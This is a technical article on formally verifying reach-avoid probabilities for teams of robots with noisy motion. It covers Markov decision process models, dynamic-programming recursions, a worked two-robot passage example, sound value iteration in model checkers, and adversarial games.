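# Formal Verification of Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Teams of Robots with Noisy Motion

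## What a reach-avoid probability measures for a team of robots

A reach-avoid probability is the chance that a system reaches its goal by a deadline without first entering a state it must avoid. For a team of robots, it is the chance that every robot reaches its target in time and that, until then, none hits an obstacle or another robot. This probability matters wherever robots share space and move imprecisely, as in automated warehouses or plans for drone traffic over cities. Wheels slip and gusts push drones sideways, so a plan with no collisions in theory may still lead to collisions in practice. Formal verification means proving something about this probability from a mathematical model of the motion, rather than estimating it from repeated runs.

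Control theorists worked out the basic mathematics between 2006 and 2010 for systems other than robots. *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Amin, Abate and colleagues, 2006) showed how to compute the largest probability of keeping a system inside a safe set for a given number of steps. Its example was a room that a thermostat has to keep between 70 and 80 °F. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) let the safe set change over time and used an example with several rooms and at most one heater running. *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (Summers and Lygeros, 2010) added a target to reach. Work on robot teams uses these definitions, but applying them to a team requires some awkward choices that don't arise with a thermostat.

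### Noisy motion as a Markov decision process

The usual model of imperfect motion is a Markov decision process (MDP). A state $s$ records everything about the robot that affects its next move, such as its grid cell, or its position and speed. An action $a$ is a command, such as "drive forward" or "wait". For each state and action, the model has a probability distribution $P(s' \mid s,a)$ over the next state $s'$. Time runs in steps $t = 0, 1, \dots, T$, up to the deadline $T$. *Multi-agent Reach-avoid MDP via Potential Games and Low-rank Policy Structure* (Casselman, Vinod and Li, 2024) extends this model to teams and reports experiments on grids where a robot that heads for a neighbouring cell gets there with probability $p$ and otherwise ends up in a random neighbouring cell.

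The model assumes that motion is Markov, meaning that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A motor that weakens as it heats up violates this assumption unless the state includes the motor's temperature, and adding it makes the model larger.

A policy is the rule that picks each action. In general, it may depend on the full history and may choose actions at random. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the time step, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. The time step matters when there is a deadline, because a robot with one step left has reason to enter a gap that it would let pass with ten steps left.

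### From one robot to a team

With $N$ robots the joint state $s = (s_1, \dots, s_N)$ lists where each of them is, and the joint action lists what each of them tries to do. If the robots' motion errors are independent, the joint model is a product:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P_i(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i).$$

Casselman and colleagues build their joint model this way. Only the noise is assumed to be independent, so the robots can still coordinate by choosing actions based on one another's positions. But a gust that pushes two drones at once, or a wet floor under the whole fleet, makes the noise correlated. The joint distribution is then no longer a product of the individual ones and needs its own model. The number of joint states also grows exponentially with the number of robots. On a grid of 36 cells, two robots have 1,296 joint states and eight robots have about 2.8 trillion.

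The unsafe set of a team includes each robot's obstacles and the collision set, which contains the joint states in which at least two robots are in the same cell ($s_i = s_j$ with $i \neq j$). In continuous space, robots practically never occupy the same point, so a collision is defined by distance instead. For example, *A Multimodal Stochastic Planning Approach for Navigation and Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) counts a collision when two robots come closer than a threshold $L$. Both definitions apply to pairs of robots, of which a team of ten has 45, so one robot's state alone does not determine whether it is in a collision.

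The best achievable reach-avoid probability can depend on what each robot knows. Under a global feedback policy, every robot's action depends on the full joint state, so all robots must share their positions before any of them can move. Under a local feedback policy, each robot acts on its own state and the current time, with no communication. Every set of local policies is also a global policy in which each robot's action does not depend on the other robots' states, so the best local success probability never exceeds the best global one.

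### Two robots and one passage

A small example lets us compare methods numerically. Robots A and B start on different sides of a shared cell that each must cross. Each robot is at its start, in the shared cell, or done. A robot can wait, which always works, or try to advance, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it is. The robots collide if both are in the shared cell at the same time. One robot may enter as the other leaves, and nothing can hit a robot that is done. The team succeeds if both robots are done by the deadline and have not collided.

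That makes nine joint states, one of them a collision. The interesting moment comes when A is in the cell, B is at its start, and both try to advance:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| A gets out and B gets in | 0.81 |
| A gets out and B stays at its start | 0.09 |
| Neither moves | 0.01 |
| A stays and B gets in: collision | 0.09 |

So B is allowed to follow A closely, but doing so is risky. The two robots need at least three steps to both get through, and three are enough only if B follows directly behind A. With a deadline of three steps, one plan is for A to enter, then both robots to advance, then B to leave, with the robots stopping if any move fails. This plan succeeds with probability $0.9 \times 0.81 \times 0.9 = 0.6561$. It ends in a collision with probability $0.9 \times 0.09 = 0.081$, and otherwise the team misses the deadline without colliding.

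A cautious plan keeps B at its start until A is done. It never causes a collision, but it needs four successful moves one after another, so it cannot succeed with a deadline of three. With a deadline of four, it succeeds with probability $0.9^4$, which is again 0.6561. With a deadline of five, one move may fail, and the probability rises to 0.9185.

### The event and its probability

A run succeeds if the joint state is in the target set at some step $t \le T$ and was safe at every earlier step. Indicator functions turn this into arithmetic. The indicator $\mathbf 1_A(s)$ is 1 if $s$ lies in the set $A$ and 0 otherwise, and multiplying indicators works like "and". Amin and colleagues used this to write the probability of staying safe as the expected value of one long product. With a target, the expression becomes a sum of products, which Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues, in *A Stochastic Games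 Framework for Verification and Control*, write in essentially this form:

$$r^{\pi}(s^0) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}\mathbf 1_{S\setminus K}(s^k)\right)\mathbf 1_K(s^t)\right].$$

Here $s^t$ is the joint state at step $t$, $S$ is the set of safe states, $K$ is the target set within $S$, and the expectation is over runs under the policy $\pi$. The term for step $t$ is 1 if the team first reaches the target at $t$, having stayed safe until then, and 0 otherwise. A run has at most one first arrival, so the sum is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, and its expectation is the probability of success.

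Software that checks probabilistic models usually takes the same requirement as a formula in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), such as one for "with probability at least 0.98, reach the target within $T$ steps and stay safe until then". *On the connections between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* (2009) links such formulas to the backward recursion that computes the probability step by step from the deadline.

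### Hitting the target, being there, and capping the risk

The formula above counts a team as successful once it has touched the target. Many papers require something stricter, that the system be in the target at the deadline itself:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\left(\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbf 1_{S}(s^t)\right)\mathbf 1_K(s^T)\right].$$

Thorpe, Ortiz and Oishi (2020), in *SReachTools Kernel Module*, distinguish the "first-hitting time" problem from the "terminal-hitting time" problem. *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions* (2012) makes the same distinction for motion in continuous time. Suppose a drone has a deadline of step 10, touches its landing pad at step 7 and drifts off at step 9. It succeeds in the hitting version, but fails in the terminal version unless it stays safe and is back on the pad at step 10. Any run that succeeds in the terminal version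 also succeeds in the hitting version, so for the same policy and sets, the terminal probability is never higher than the hitting probability. A lower bound on the terminal probability is therefore also a lower bound on the hitting probability, but a lower bound on the hitting probability is not necessarily one on the terminal probability. Readers comparing figures from two papers need to check which version each paper used.

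The two versions give the same probability when the system stays in the target once it arrives. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) therefore freezes the system the moment it reaches the target or leaves the safe set. The probability that the frozen system is in the target at step $t$ then equals the probability that the original system has safely reached the target by step $t$. The rules in the passage example already have this effect, because a robot's status no longer changes once it is done.

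The unsafe set can also move. *A stochastic reach-avoid problem with random obstacles* considers obstacles that move randomly and requires the system to avoid them only at the steps before it reaches the target.

Both versions score a late team and a crashed team as zero, though a warehouse manager would treat these failures very differently. In the passage example, the close-following plan with a deadline of three and the cautious plan with a deadline of four have the same reach-avoid probability, 0.6561, but the robots collide in about one run in twelve under the close-following plan. Another version therefore maximises the probability of reaching the target before the unsafe set, subject to a cap on the probability of ever entering the unsafe set. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) studies this version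 without a deadline.

$$\max_{\pi}\ \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}[\text{reach } K \text{ before } U] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}[\text{ever enter } U] \le 1-\delta,$$

where $U$ is the unsafe set and $\delta$ the safety level.

Capping the collision probability can make randomness necessary for the best policy. Casselman and colleagues note that without a cap, some deterministic policy is optimal among all global feedback policies. This fails even in the passage example when the deadline is three steps and the cap is 0.05. A deterministic policy either sends B in behind A at the second step, which breaks the cap, or does not, which makes success impossible. If B instead follows with probability 0.617, the collision probability falls to 0.05 and the team succeeds with probability 0.405.

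Omidi and colleagues give a three-state example in which the policy also has to change over time or use memory. A system starts in a neutral state, where it can try to reach the target or hold still. Each try leaves it in the neutral state with probability 0.9, sends it to the target with probability $0.1(1-\beta)$, and sends it to an unsafe state with probability $0.1\beta$. Suppose $\beta = 0.2$ and the probability of ending up unsafe is capped at 0.16. A stationary policy that tries with any positive probability will keep trying until the system leaves the neutral state, so it ends up unsafe with probability 0.2. The only stationary policy that respects the cap never tries, and so never reaches the target. But a policy that tosses a coin once at the start, then tries forever with probability 0.8 and otherwise holds still forever, ends up unsafe with probability 0.16 and reaches the target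 with probability 0.64. As $\beta$ shrinks, with the cap set at $\beta(1-\beta)$, the difference between the two policies' probabilities of reaching the target approaches one. The example is contrived, but the same effect appears in a less extreme six-state problem with a cap of 0.15, where the stationary policy they derive from the optimal solution reaches the target with probability 0.38 and the switching policy with probability 0.54.

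A controller that minimises energy use subject to a required reach-avoid probability will deliberately fail some runs if failing saves energy. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) simulated a delivery robot that had to use as little energy as possible while reaching its target safely with probability 0.6, which allowed it to fail four times in ten. The standard controller occasionally abandoned the delivery, because an abandoned run uses little energy, and took a long, safe route the rest of the time. Minimising only the energy used in successful runs reduced the average for those runs from 21.8 to 19.7.

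### What only a team has to settle

Casselman and colleagues require all robots to be in their targets at the deadline and no two robots to share a state at any step. Their reward for a run is the product

$$\prod_{i}\mathbf 1[s_i^T \in K_i]\ \prod_{t=0}^{T}\ \prod_{i<j}\mathbf 1[s_i^t \neq s_j^t],$$

where $K_i$ is robot $i$'s target set. One zero factor anywhere makes the whole product zero, so one straggler fails the team. This is harsh in large fleets. Fifty robots that each arrive with probability 0.99, independently and with no collisions whatever, all arrive with probability only 0.605.

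A looser reading lets each robot reach its target at its own time, without requiring all of them to be there at once. If robots may leave their targets again, the joint state must then record whether each robot has already reached its target, which can multiply the number of joint states by $2^N$. If robots stay put on arrival, the two readings are equivalent.

If robots stay put after arriving, the model must also specify whether others can run into them. This question came up long ago in multi-agent pathfinding, which plans for teams whose motion is perfectly reliable. Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019) report in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* that most earlier work assumed "stay at target", where an arrived robot blocks its cell for the others, while some newer work assumed "disappear at target". *A General Framework for Dynamic MAPF using Multi-Shot ASP and Tunnels* (2025) widens the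 formal definition so that either assumption can be stated explicitly. The passage example uses disappearance. If finished robots instead had to park in a corridor that others still need, the same motion noise would give a lower success probability, possibly zero.

Stern and colleagues distinguish a vertex conflict (two robots occupy one cell at the same step), a following conflict (one robot enters a cell that another occupied a step earlier) and a swapping conflict (two robots trade cells in a single step). All the earlier work they know of forbids vertex conflicts. Most search-based planners also forbid swaps but allow following, some other methods forbid following as well, and some work on robots that hand over payloads allows swaps. The product above tests only for vertex conflicts, so two robots that meet head-on in a narrow aisle can trade cells and count as safe, even though solid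 robots would collide. To exclude swaps, the indicator has to check two successive joint states instead of one, and the computation has to account for both. The passage allows following, and a deadline of three is feasible only because it does.

Collisions between time steps are harder to correct for. Suppose two robots drive at each other at one metre per second, and the model checks their distance once a second. They can be a metre apart at two consecutive checks, having driven through each other in between. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) notes that a lower bound on the collision risk at the discrete steps should also hold for the continuous motion, because the checks cover only some of the moments at which a collision can happen. For the same reason, the discrete-time success probability can exceed the true one, so a lower bound proved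 for the discrete model may not hold for the moving robots.

Finer steps help, but they cause a different error in the common shortcut of adding up the collision probabilities of the individual steps. According to *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020), this sum underestimates the risk when the steps are too coarse and counts the same colliding run several times when they are too fine. For linear motion under Brownian noise, *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2022) derives rigorous upper bounds on the continuous-time risk from probabilities at the discrete steps alone. The bounds rely on the reflection principle. By this principle, a driftless Brownian path that has touched a line is equally likely to end on either side of it, so the probability that it touches the line at some moment is twice the probability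 that it ends beyond the line.

### Verification, synthesis, bounds and estimates

Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a random process with one success probability for each start state. Verification computes or bounds that probability, while synthesis looks for a good policy, ideally the best one. For safety, Amin and colleagues state explicitly that the start states that are safe enough under an assigned policy are a subset of those that are safe enough under the best policy. A poor verification result may thus mean only that the policy is poor. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly divides the start states by whether any policy can meet a probability threshold $p$. Where one can, the method looks for a low-cost policy that does so. Elsewhere, it tries to raise the probability.

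Two further variations are common. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) distinguishes verification from a single start state from "uniform" verification, where one guarantee must cover a whole set of start states. When someone outside the team is also moving, Ding and colleagues take the worst case over that opponent's behaviour. The resulting figure holds for any opponent the model covers, but may be far too pessimistic if the opponent is an ordinary forklift driver.

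Exact reach-avoid probabilities are often infeasible to compute, so methods give a bound or an estimate instead. A sound lower bound provably does not exceed the true probability, under stated assumptions, but it may be loose. A bound of 0.3 is correct for a team whose true probability is 0.95, but it is nearly useless. An estimate should be close to the true probability and may lie above or below it. The 2025 multimodal planner, for instance, estimates the collision probability as the fraction of sampled trajectories that come closer than $L$. Such fractions are most misleading when failures are rare. If the true collision probability is 2%, a hundred independent samples contain no collision about 13% of the time. Thorpe and colleagues estimate success probabilities from observed transitions without a model of the dynamics, and they measured the error against an exact computation on a small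 test system. Statistical methods can also produce bounds, but these come with a confidence, which is the probability over the random data that the procedure gives a correct bound. The confidence is separate from the reach-avoid probability.

A proof of a reach-avoid probability is sound only relative to its model. If the model assumes that the robots in the passage advance with probability 0.9 but they actually advance with probability 0.8, the close-following plan succeeds with probability 0.41 instead of the proven 0.6561. One remedy is an interval MDP, in which each transition probability is known only to lie within a range and the bound must hold for every value in that range.

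## Computing the best probability over all robots' positions at once

If the team's model is a finite MDP and every robot can know where all the others are, a computer can find the best achievable reach-avoid probability exactly, apart from rounding. It works backwards from the deadline, when every joint state is either a success or a failure. One step earlier, the best joint action is the one most likely to produce a success. At each step before that, the best action is the one most likely to lead to success if the team acts optimally afterwards. This method is called dynamic programming. Abate and colleagues worked it out for staying safe, and Summers and Lygeros extended it to reaching a target in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*.

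### The recursion

Let the value function $V_k(s)$ be the highest probability of success from joint state $s$ with $k$ steps left. As before, $S$ is the set of safe joint states and $K$ is the target set inside it. Then $V_0(s)$ is 1 on $K$ and 0 everywhere else, and for $k \ge 1$

$$V_k(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\in K,\\ 0 & \text{if } s\notin S,\\ \displaystyle\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{k-1}(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

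Collision states lie outside $S$, so their value is 0. With deadline $T$ and start state $s^0$, the answer is $V_T(s^0)$.

The recursion comes straight out of the sum of products that defines the reach-avoid probability. Fix a policy $\pi$ for now. The term for step 0 is $\mathbf 1_K(s^0)$. Every later term contains the factor $\mathbf 1_{S\setminus K}(s^0)$, because a team can only arrive for the first time later if it is safe and not yet at the target now. Pulling that factor out gives

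$$r^{\pi}(s^0)=\mathbf 1_K(s^0)+\mathbf 1_{S\setminus K}(s^0)\;\mathbb E^{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\mathbf 1_{S\setminus K}(s^k)\right)\mathbf 1_K(s^t)\right].$$

The expression inside the expectation has the same form as the original, but it starts one step later and has one fewer step to run. Averaging it over the possible next states gives the recursion for a fixed policy, with the policy's action in place of the maximum above. For pure safety problems, the same algebra works on a single product, and Abate and colleagues prove that case first.

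Induction on $k$ justifies the maximum in the recursion. Suppose $V_{k-1}(s')$ is the best achievable probability from every $s'$ with $k-1$ steps left. Whatever action a policy takes now, its success probability is the average, over the next states, of its success probability from each of them. Since its probability from $s'$ is at most $V_{k-1}(s')$, the average cannot exceed the maximum in the recursion. The team achieves this maximum by taking the maximising action now and playing optimally afterwards. This is possible because a feedback policy can choose its action separately in every joint state, so one policy can be optimal from all the next states at once.

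The proof in Abate and colleagues is longer because their states are continuous and their controllers may choose from infinitely many inputs. In that setting, policies may approach the best value without any policy attaining it, so they carry an error $\varepsilon$ through the induction. They also remark that an optimal policy is guaranteed to exist when the sets of inputs are finite, as they are for a robot that picks from "north", "south", "east", "west" and "wait".

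In the terminal version, where robots must be at their targets at the deadline itself, a target state no longer has the value 1 while steps remain, because the team could still drift off it. In Casselman and colleagues' team recursion, each value is the best expected next value, multiplied by indicators that are 0 if any two robots share a state.

### Why the joint state and the clock are enough

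A policy could in principle remember the whole run and toss coins. Neither ability raises the success probability here.

Memory doesn't help because the motion is Markov and the past affects the score only as a factor of 0 or 1. Markov motion means that, once the current joint state is known, the past has no influence on the future. The factor is 0 if the team has already failed, and then nothing it does now matters. Otherwise the factor is 1, and the remaining problem is the same whatever route the team took. If the score counted fuel against a budget, memory could help unless the state included the fuel used so far.

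Choosing actions at random doesn't help because the value of a random choice is the weighted average of the actions' values, which never exceeds the largest of them.

The clock does matter, since $V_{k-1}$ changes with $k$ and the maximising action can change with it. The passage example has such a change.

### The passage example by hand

The two robots are interchangeable, so the nine joint states reduce to six. The value is 1 when both robots are done and 0 when both are in the cell, which leaves four values to compute.

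Suppose one robot is done. If the other is in the cell, it needs one successful move in $k$ tries, which has probability $1-0.1^k$. If it is still at its start, it needs two successes in $k$ tries, which has probability $1-0.1^k-k\cdot 0.9\cdot 0.1^{k-1}$.

Now suppose the leader is in the cell and the follower is at its start. The leader should always try to leave, and the follower can wait or enter. Write $D$ for done, $C$ for in the cell and $B$ for still at the start, so that $V_k(C,B)$ is the value of this situation. The two options are worth

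$$\text{wait: } 0.9\,V_{k-1}(D,B)+0.1\,V_{k-1}(C,B),$$

$$\text{enter: } 0.81\,V_{k-1}(D,C)+0.09\,V_{k-1}(D,B)+0.01\,V_{k-1}(C,B).$$

The weights for entering add up to 0.91 because the remaining 0.09 is the probability of a collision, which has value 0. When both robots are at the start, one should go while the other holds, which gives $0.9\,V_{k-1}(C,B)+0.1\,V_{k-1}(B,B)$. If both went, they would collide with probability 0.81.

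| Steps left | One done, other in cell | One done, other at start | Leader in cell, follower waits | Leader in cell, follower enters | Both at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.7290 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.8019 | 0.8821 | 0.6561 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.9963 | 0.9630 | 0.9055 | 0.8595 |
| 5 | 1.0000 | 0.9995 | 0.9930 | 0.9092 | 0.9527 |
| 6 | 1.0000 | 0.9999 | 0.9989 | 0.9099 | 0.9889 |

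The best reach-avoid probability is 0.656 with a deadline of three steps, 0.859 with four, 0.953 with five and 0.989 with six. The cautious plan, which always holds the follower back until the leader is done, gives 0.656 with four steps and 0.919 with five.

With three steps left and the leader still in the cell, the follower should enter (0.882 against 0.802). With four left, it should wait (0.963 against 0.905). Subtracting one option from the other shows why:

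$$\text{enter}-\text{wait}=0.81\,\bigl[V_{k-1}(D,C)-V_{k-1}(D,B)\bigr]-0.09\,V_{k-1}(C,B).$$

The first term is the gain from entering when both moves succeed, which puts the follower one move further along. The second is the loss from entering when the leader gets stuck, because the robots collide when waiting would have left them in a good position. With three steps left, the gain is $0.81\times 0.18=0.146$ and the loss is $0.09\times 0.729=0.066$. With four left, the gain falls to 0.022 because a follower at its start already has three tries for two moves, so being one move further along is worth much less. The loss rises to 0.079 because the position lost in a collision is now better.

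A policy without a clock can't make this switch. With a deadline of five, always entering behind the leader succeeds with probability 0.901 and always waiting with 0.919, compared with 0.953 for the policy that uses the clock.

The computed policy can be unsafe in states where the table's value is 0. With two steps left and both robots at the start, the team cannot make the deadline, so every joint action has the value 0, whether both robots stop or both drive into the cell at once. A program that breaks ties by taking the first action in its list may well pick the crash. Anyone who plans to run the policy on real robots should add a tie-breaking rule that favours safety.

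### Without a deadline

Some tasks have no deadline. In the hitting version, extra time cannot lower the probability of success, so $V_k(s)$ never decreases as $k$ grows. Since it is also at most 1, it converges to a limit $V(s)$, the best probability of ever reaching the target safely. This limit satisfies the recursion with $V$ on both sides. In the passage example, the limit is 1 from the starting state because the cautious plan eventually succeeds.

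Satisfying that equation doesn't pin the answer down, though. Take the three-state system from the earlier discussion of capped risk. In the neutral state it can hold still, or try, which leaves it where it is with probability 0.9, reaches the target with probability 0.08 and ends unsafe with probability 0.02. The best policy keeps trying and reaches the target with probability $0.08/0.10=0.8$. The equation for the neutral state's value is

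$$v=\max(v,\;0.9v+0.08),$$

and every $v$ from 0.8 up to 1 solves it, because holding still trivially preserves any value. The true probability is the smallest solution, or least fixed point. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) states the general characterisation in this form.

The same tie can also produce a bad policy. At $v=0.8$, holding still and trying have equal value, but a system that holds still forever never arrives. A policy for the problem without a deadline must therefore choose a tied action that makes progress.

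A linear program can find the smallest solution directly. It minimises the sum of all $v(s)$, with $v(s)=1$ on the target, $v(s)=0$ on unsafe states, $v(s)\ge 0$ elsewhere, and

$$v(s)\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\qquad\text{for every remaining state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

In the three-state system, the constraint for trying is $v\ge 0.9v+0.08$, so the minimum is 0.8. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) reports that software more often uses value iteration, which applies the recursion repeatedly, because it scales better. With a deadline of $T$ steps, $T$ rounds are enough, but without a deadline the method needs a rule for when to stop.

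Stopping when the values hardly change is unsound because the remaining error can be much larger than the last change, especially when convergence is slow. In the three-state system, the value after $n$ rounds is $0.8\,(1-0.9^n)$, and the remaining error is always nine times the last change. If the system stayed put with probability 0.9999 instead of 0.9, the error would be 9,999 times the last change.

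Real tools can stop iterating too early and return an inaccurate probability. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm, two widely used probabilistic model checkers, on a small MDP whose true answer is 0.75. Both returned 0.7248 with a stopping threshold of $10^{-6}$ and 0.7497 with $10^{-8}$. Neither tool indicated how far off its results were.

Here the error makes the success probability too low, which is harmless for a lower bound. But the same calculation is often used to compute the probability of a collision, and underestimating that makes the robots seem safer than they are.

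Interval iteration fixes this by running the recursion twice, once from all zeros and once from all ones (apart from the states whose value is certain), and stopping when the two results are close. The true value lies between them in every round. For the three-state system with only the "try" action, the gap after $n$ rounds is $0.9^n$, so after 125 rounds it is below $2\times 10^{-6}$ and the midpoint is within $10^{-6}$ of the true value. With interval iteration, both tools got the right answer on Quatmann and Katoen's MDP after about 300,000 rounds.

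If the "hold still" action is added back, the upper run stays at 1 forever, since $\max(1,\,0.98)=1$. The cause is an end component, a set of states in which some policy can keep the system indefinitely. End components are common in robot teams. If every robot can reliably wait, every joint state is an end component. Before iterating from above, the software therefore merges each end component into a single state and keeps only the actions that lead out of it.

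Quatmann and Katoen compute an upper bound with less work by splitting the probability into reaching the target within $k$ rounds and reaching it later. They bound the second part using the probability that the run is still undecided after $k$ rounds. In the three-state system, if the policy is to try in every round, one round gives a success probability of 0.08 and leaves 0.9 undecided, so the upper and lower bounds both equal $0.08/(1-0.9) = 0.8$. The bounds don't meet this quickly in real models, and the average speed-up on Quatmann and Katoen's benchmarks was about 20%.

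In *Optimistic Value Iteration*, Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) take the lower bound from ordinary value iteration, guess a slightly higher number, and try to prove that the guess is an upper bound using the inequality in the linear program. A guess of 0.801 passes because $0.9\times 0.801+0.08=0.8009$, which is no larger than 0.801. A guess of 0.799 fails because the same calculation gives 0.7991, which is larger than the guess. Letting robots hold still does not invalidate the proof, so end components do not need to be merged first. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists interval, optimistic and sound value iteration as the main earlier approaches of this kind.

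### What the model checkers do

PRISM and Storm are probabilistic model checkers, programs that take a Markov model and a formal requirement and compute whether the model meets the requirement, or with what probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into building the model, solving its equations and extracting diagnostic information such as the best policy. Users describe the model in a compact language, commonly PRISM's own, or, for Storm, in Python. They give an initial state, the available actions and the transition rule, and the software explores from the initial state and stores only the part of the model it can reach. The tutorial's example is a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. A reduced version of the game has 90 states, and the full version has about 22,500.

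For the passage, a user would describe the two robots' moves, label the joint states "done" and "collision", and ask PRISM for

`Pmax=? [ !"collision" U<=4 "done" ]`

That is the maximum probability of staying out of collision until both robots are done, within four steps. The answer is 0.859491.

A requirement can also specify whether some policy or every policy must satisfy it, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. Here, some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.85, but not every policy does, since a policy can keep the robots still. Verifying an existing controller means fixing its actions first, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

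The simplest policies that Volk and colleagues describe are memoryless, meaning that the action depends only on the current state. With a deadline, a memoryless policy isn't enough unless the state includes the clock, which multiplies the number of states by up to $T+1$.

### What each extra robot costs

Suppose each robot moves on 40 cells and has 4 commands. Three robots then have $40^3=64{,}000$ joint states and $4^3=64$ joint actions. Excluding states where robots share a cell only reduces the number of joint states to 59,280.

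For every joint state and joint action, the recursion adds up the values of the possible next joint states. If each robot's move has $b$ possible outcomes, a joint move has $b^N$, and one backward step takes about

$$\bigl(|S_i|\cdot|A_i|\cdot b\bigr)^N$$

multiplications, where $|S_i|$ and $|A_i|$ are the numbers of states and commands of a single robot. With $b=4$, every extra robot multiplies the work by 640.

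| Robots | Joint states | Joint actions | Multiplications per backward step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 | 640 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 16 | 409,600 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 64 | 262 million |
| 4 | 2.56 million | 256 | 168 billion |
| 5 | 102 million | 1,024 | 107 trillion |

A laptop can easily compute the best probability for three robots. For five robots and a deadline of 100 steps, the computation takes about $10^{16}$ multiplications, and adding a sixth robot increases that number by another factor of 640.

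If the robots' motion errors are independent, the program can avoid some of this work by averaging over one robot's outcomes at a time and reusing the partial results. This cuts the three-robot step from 262 million multiplications to about 21.5 million. Each extra robot then multiplies the work by about 160 instead of 640, so the program can handle perhaps one more robot than it could otherwise.

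Memory use also grows because the robots need a stored action for every joint state at every step, even though the computation only needs the latest value function. For three robots and a deadline of 50, the table has 3.2 million entries. Casselman and colleagues add a third burden, the communication that a global feedback policy needs, and study local feedback policies to reduce all three.

Model checkers can handle larger models than these counts suggest when the models are regular. Parker (2023), in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, points to decision diagrams, which store repeated parts of a model only once. He still calls scalability a perennial issue and reports only limited progress on methods that analyse a system component by component.

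### When someone else is moving

The recursion so far assumes that the team controls everything except the noise. Ding and colleagues add an opponent, whose action $d$ also affects the next state and who wants the team to fail. On states that are safe and not yet in the target, the recursion becomes

$$V_k(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{d}\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,d)\,V_{k-1}(s').$$

The order of the two operations matters because the controller commits to an action first, and the opponent picks its worst response knowing that action. As before, the proof shows that one policy guarantees at least $V_T$ against every opponent, and that one opponent strategy holds every policy to at most $V_T$. Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues, in *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games*, describe the resulting policy as robust, because the success probability stays the same or rises if the opponent chooses anything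 other than its worst response.

Letting the opponent move after seeing the robot's choice gives a conservative success probability. Suppose a robot and a forklift meet head-on in an aisle with two lanes, each picks a lane, and they crash if they pick the same one. If the forklift can react to the robot's choice, the robot's success probability is 0. If they choose at the same moment, the robot can toss a coin and avoid a crash with probability 0.5 whatever the forklift does, while a predictable choice could still make a crash certain. With simultaneous moves, the robot may therefore need to randomize, which was unnecessary in the cooperative problem. Ding and colleagues avoid this by letting the opponent move second, and accept a more pessimistic result. PRISM-games, the extension of PRISM to several players, handles simultaneous moves by solving a small matrix game with a linear program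 in every state, as Parker describes. He notes that it is unclear how to combine this step with decision diagrams, which makes large models harder to solve.

In the passage example, if both robots start outside and there is no deadline, robot A can get through with probability 1 when B cooperates, but can guarantee only 0.083 when B may do anything its controls allow. If A tries to enter, B hurts A's chances most by trying to enter too. They then collide with probability 0.81, and with probability 0.09 B gets in alone and can block the cell forever. With probability 0.09 A gets in alone, and from there it escapes with probability $0.9/0.99=0.909$ even if B keeps ramming. A gains nothing by waiting, because B can wait as well. Allowing for the 1% of rounds in which neither moves gives the guaranteed probability of 0.083.

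The adversarial version makes most sense when the other party's intentions are unknown. Kamgarpour and colleagues use it for a quadrotor that has to hover over a moving ground vehicle, treating the vehicle's acceleration as the opponent. Ding and colleagues apply it to two aircraft in a conflict, where one pilot's intent is unknown and wind pushes both aircraft.

Each aircraft in that example flies at 6 nautical miles a minute and can go straight or turn left or right at one degree a second. The controlled aircraft has to stay at least 5 nautical miles from the other for 2.5 minutes, which the model divides into ten steps of 15 seconds. A conflict depends only on the aircraft's relative position and heading, so the state needs three numbers instead of six. A grid of $121\times 81\times 73$ points, about 715,000, covers the relevant region. The computation finds the starting states from which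 the worst-case conflict probability is at least 1%. From any other state in the region, the controlled aircraft avoids a conflict with probability above 99%, whatever the other aircraft does. The policy is computed before the flight and stored as a lookup table.

Those percentages are numerical approximations, not proven bounds. The aircraft move continuously, and Ding and colleagues leave for future work a proof that the grid values converge to the true ones in the game setting. Building finite models with proven error bounds requires further theory. Two aircraft flying head-on get 3 nautical miles closer between checks, so the discrete model can miss part of a close pass. The example also covers only one pair of aircraft. For a busier sky, Ding and colleagues suggest computing conflict probabilities pair by pair and letting controllers deal first with the pairs above a threshold. This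 sets priorities but doesn't give a success probability for the whole airspace.

### When collisions have a cap

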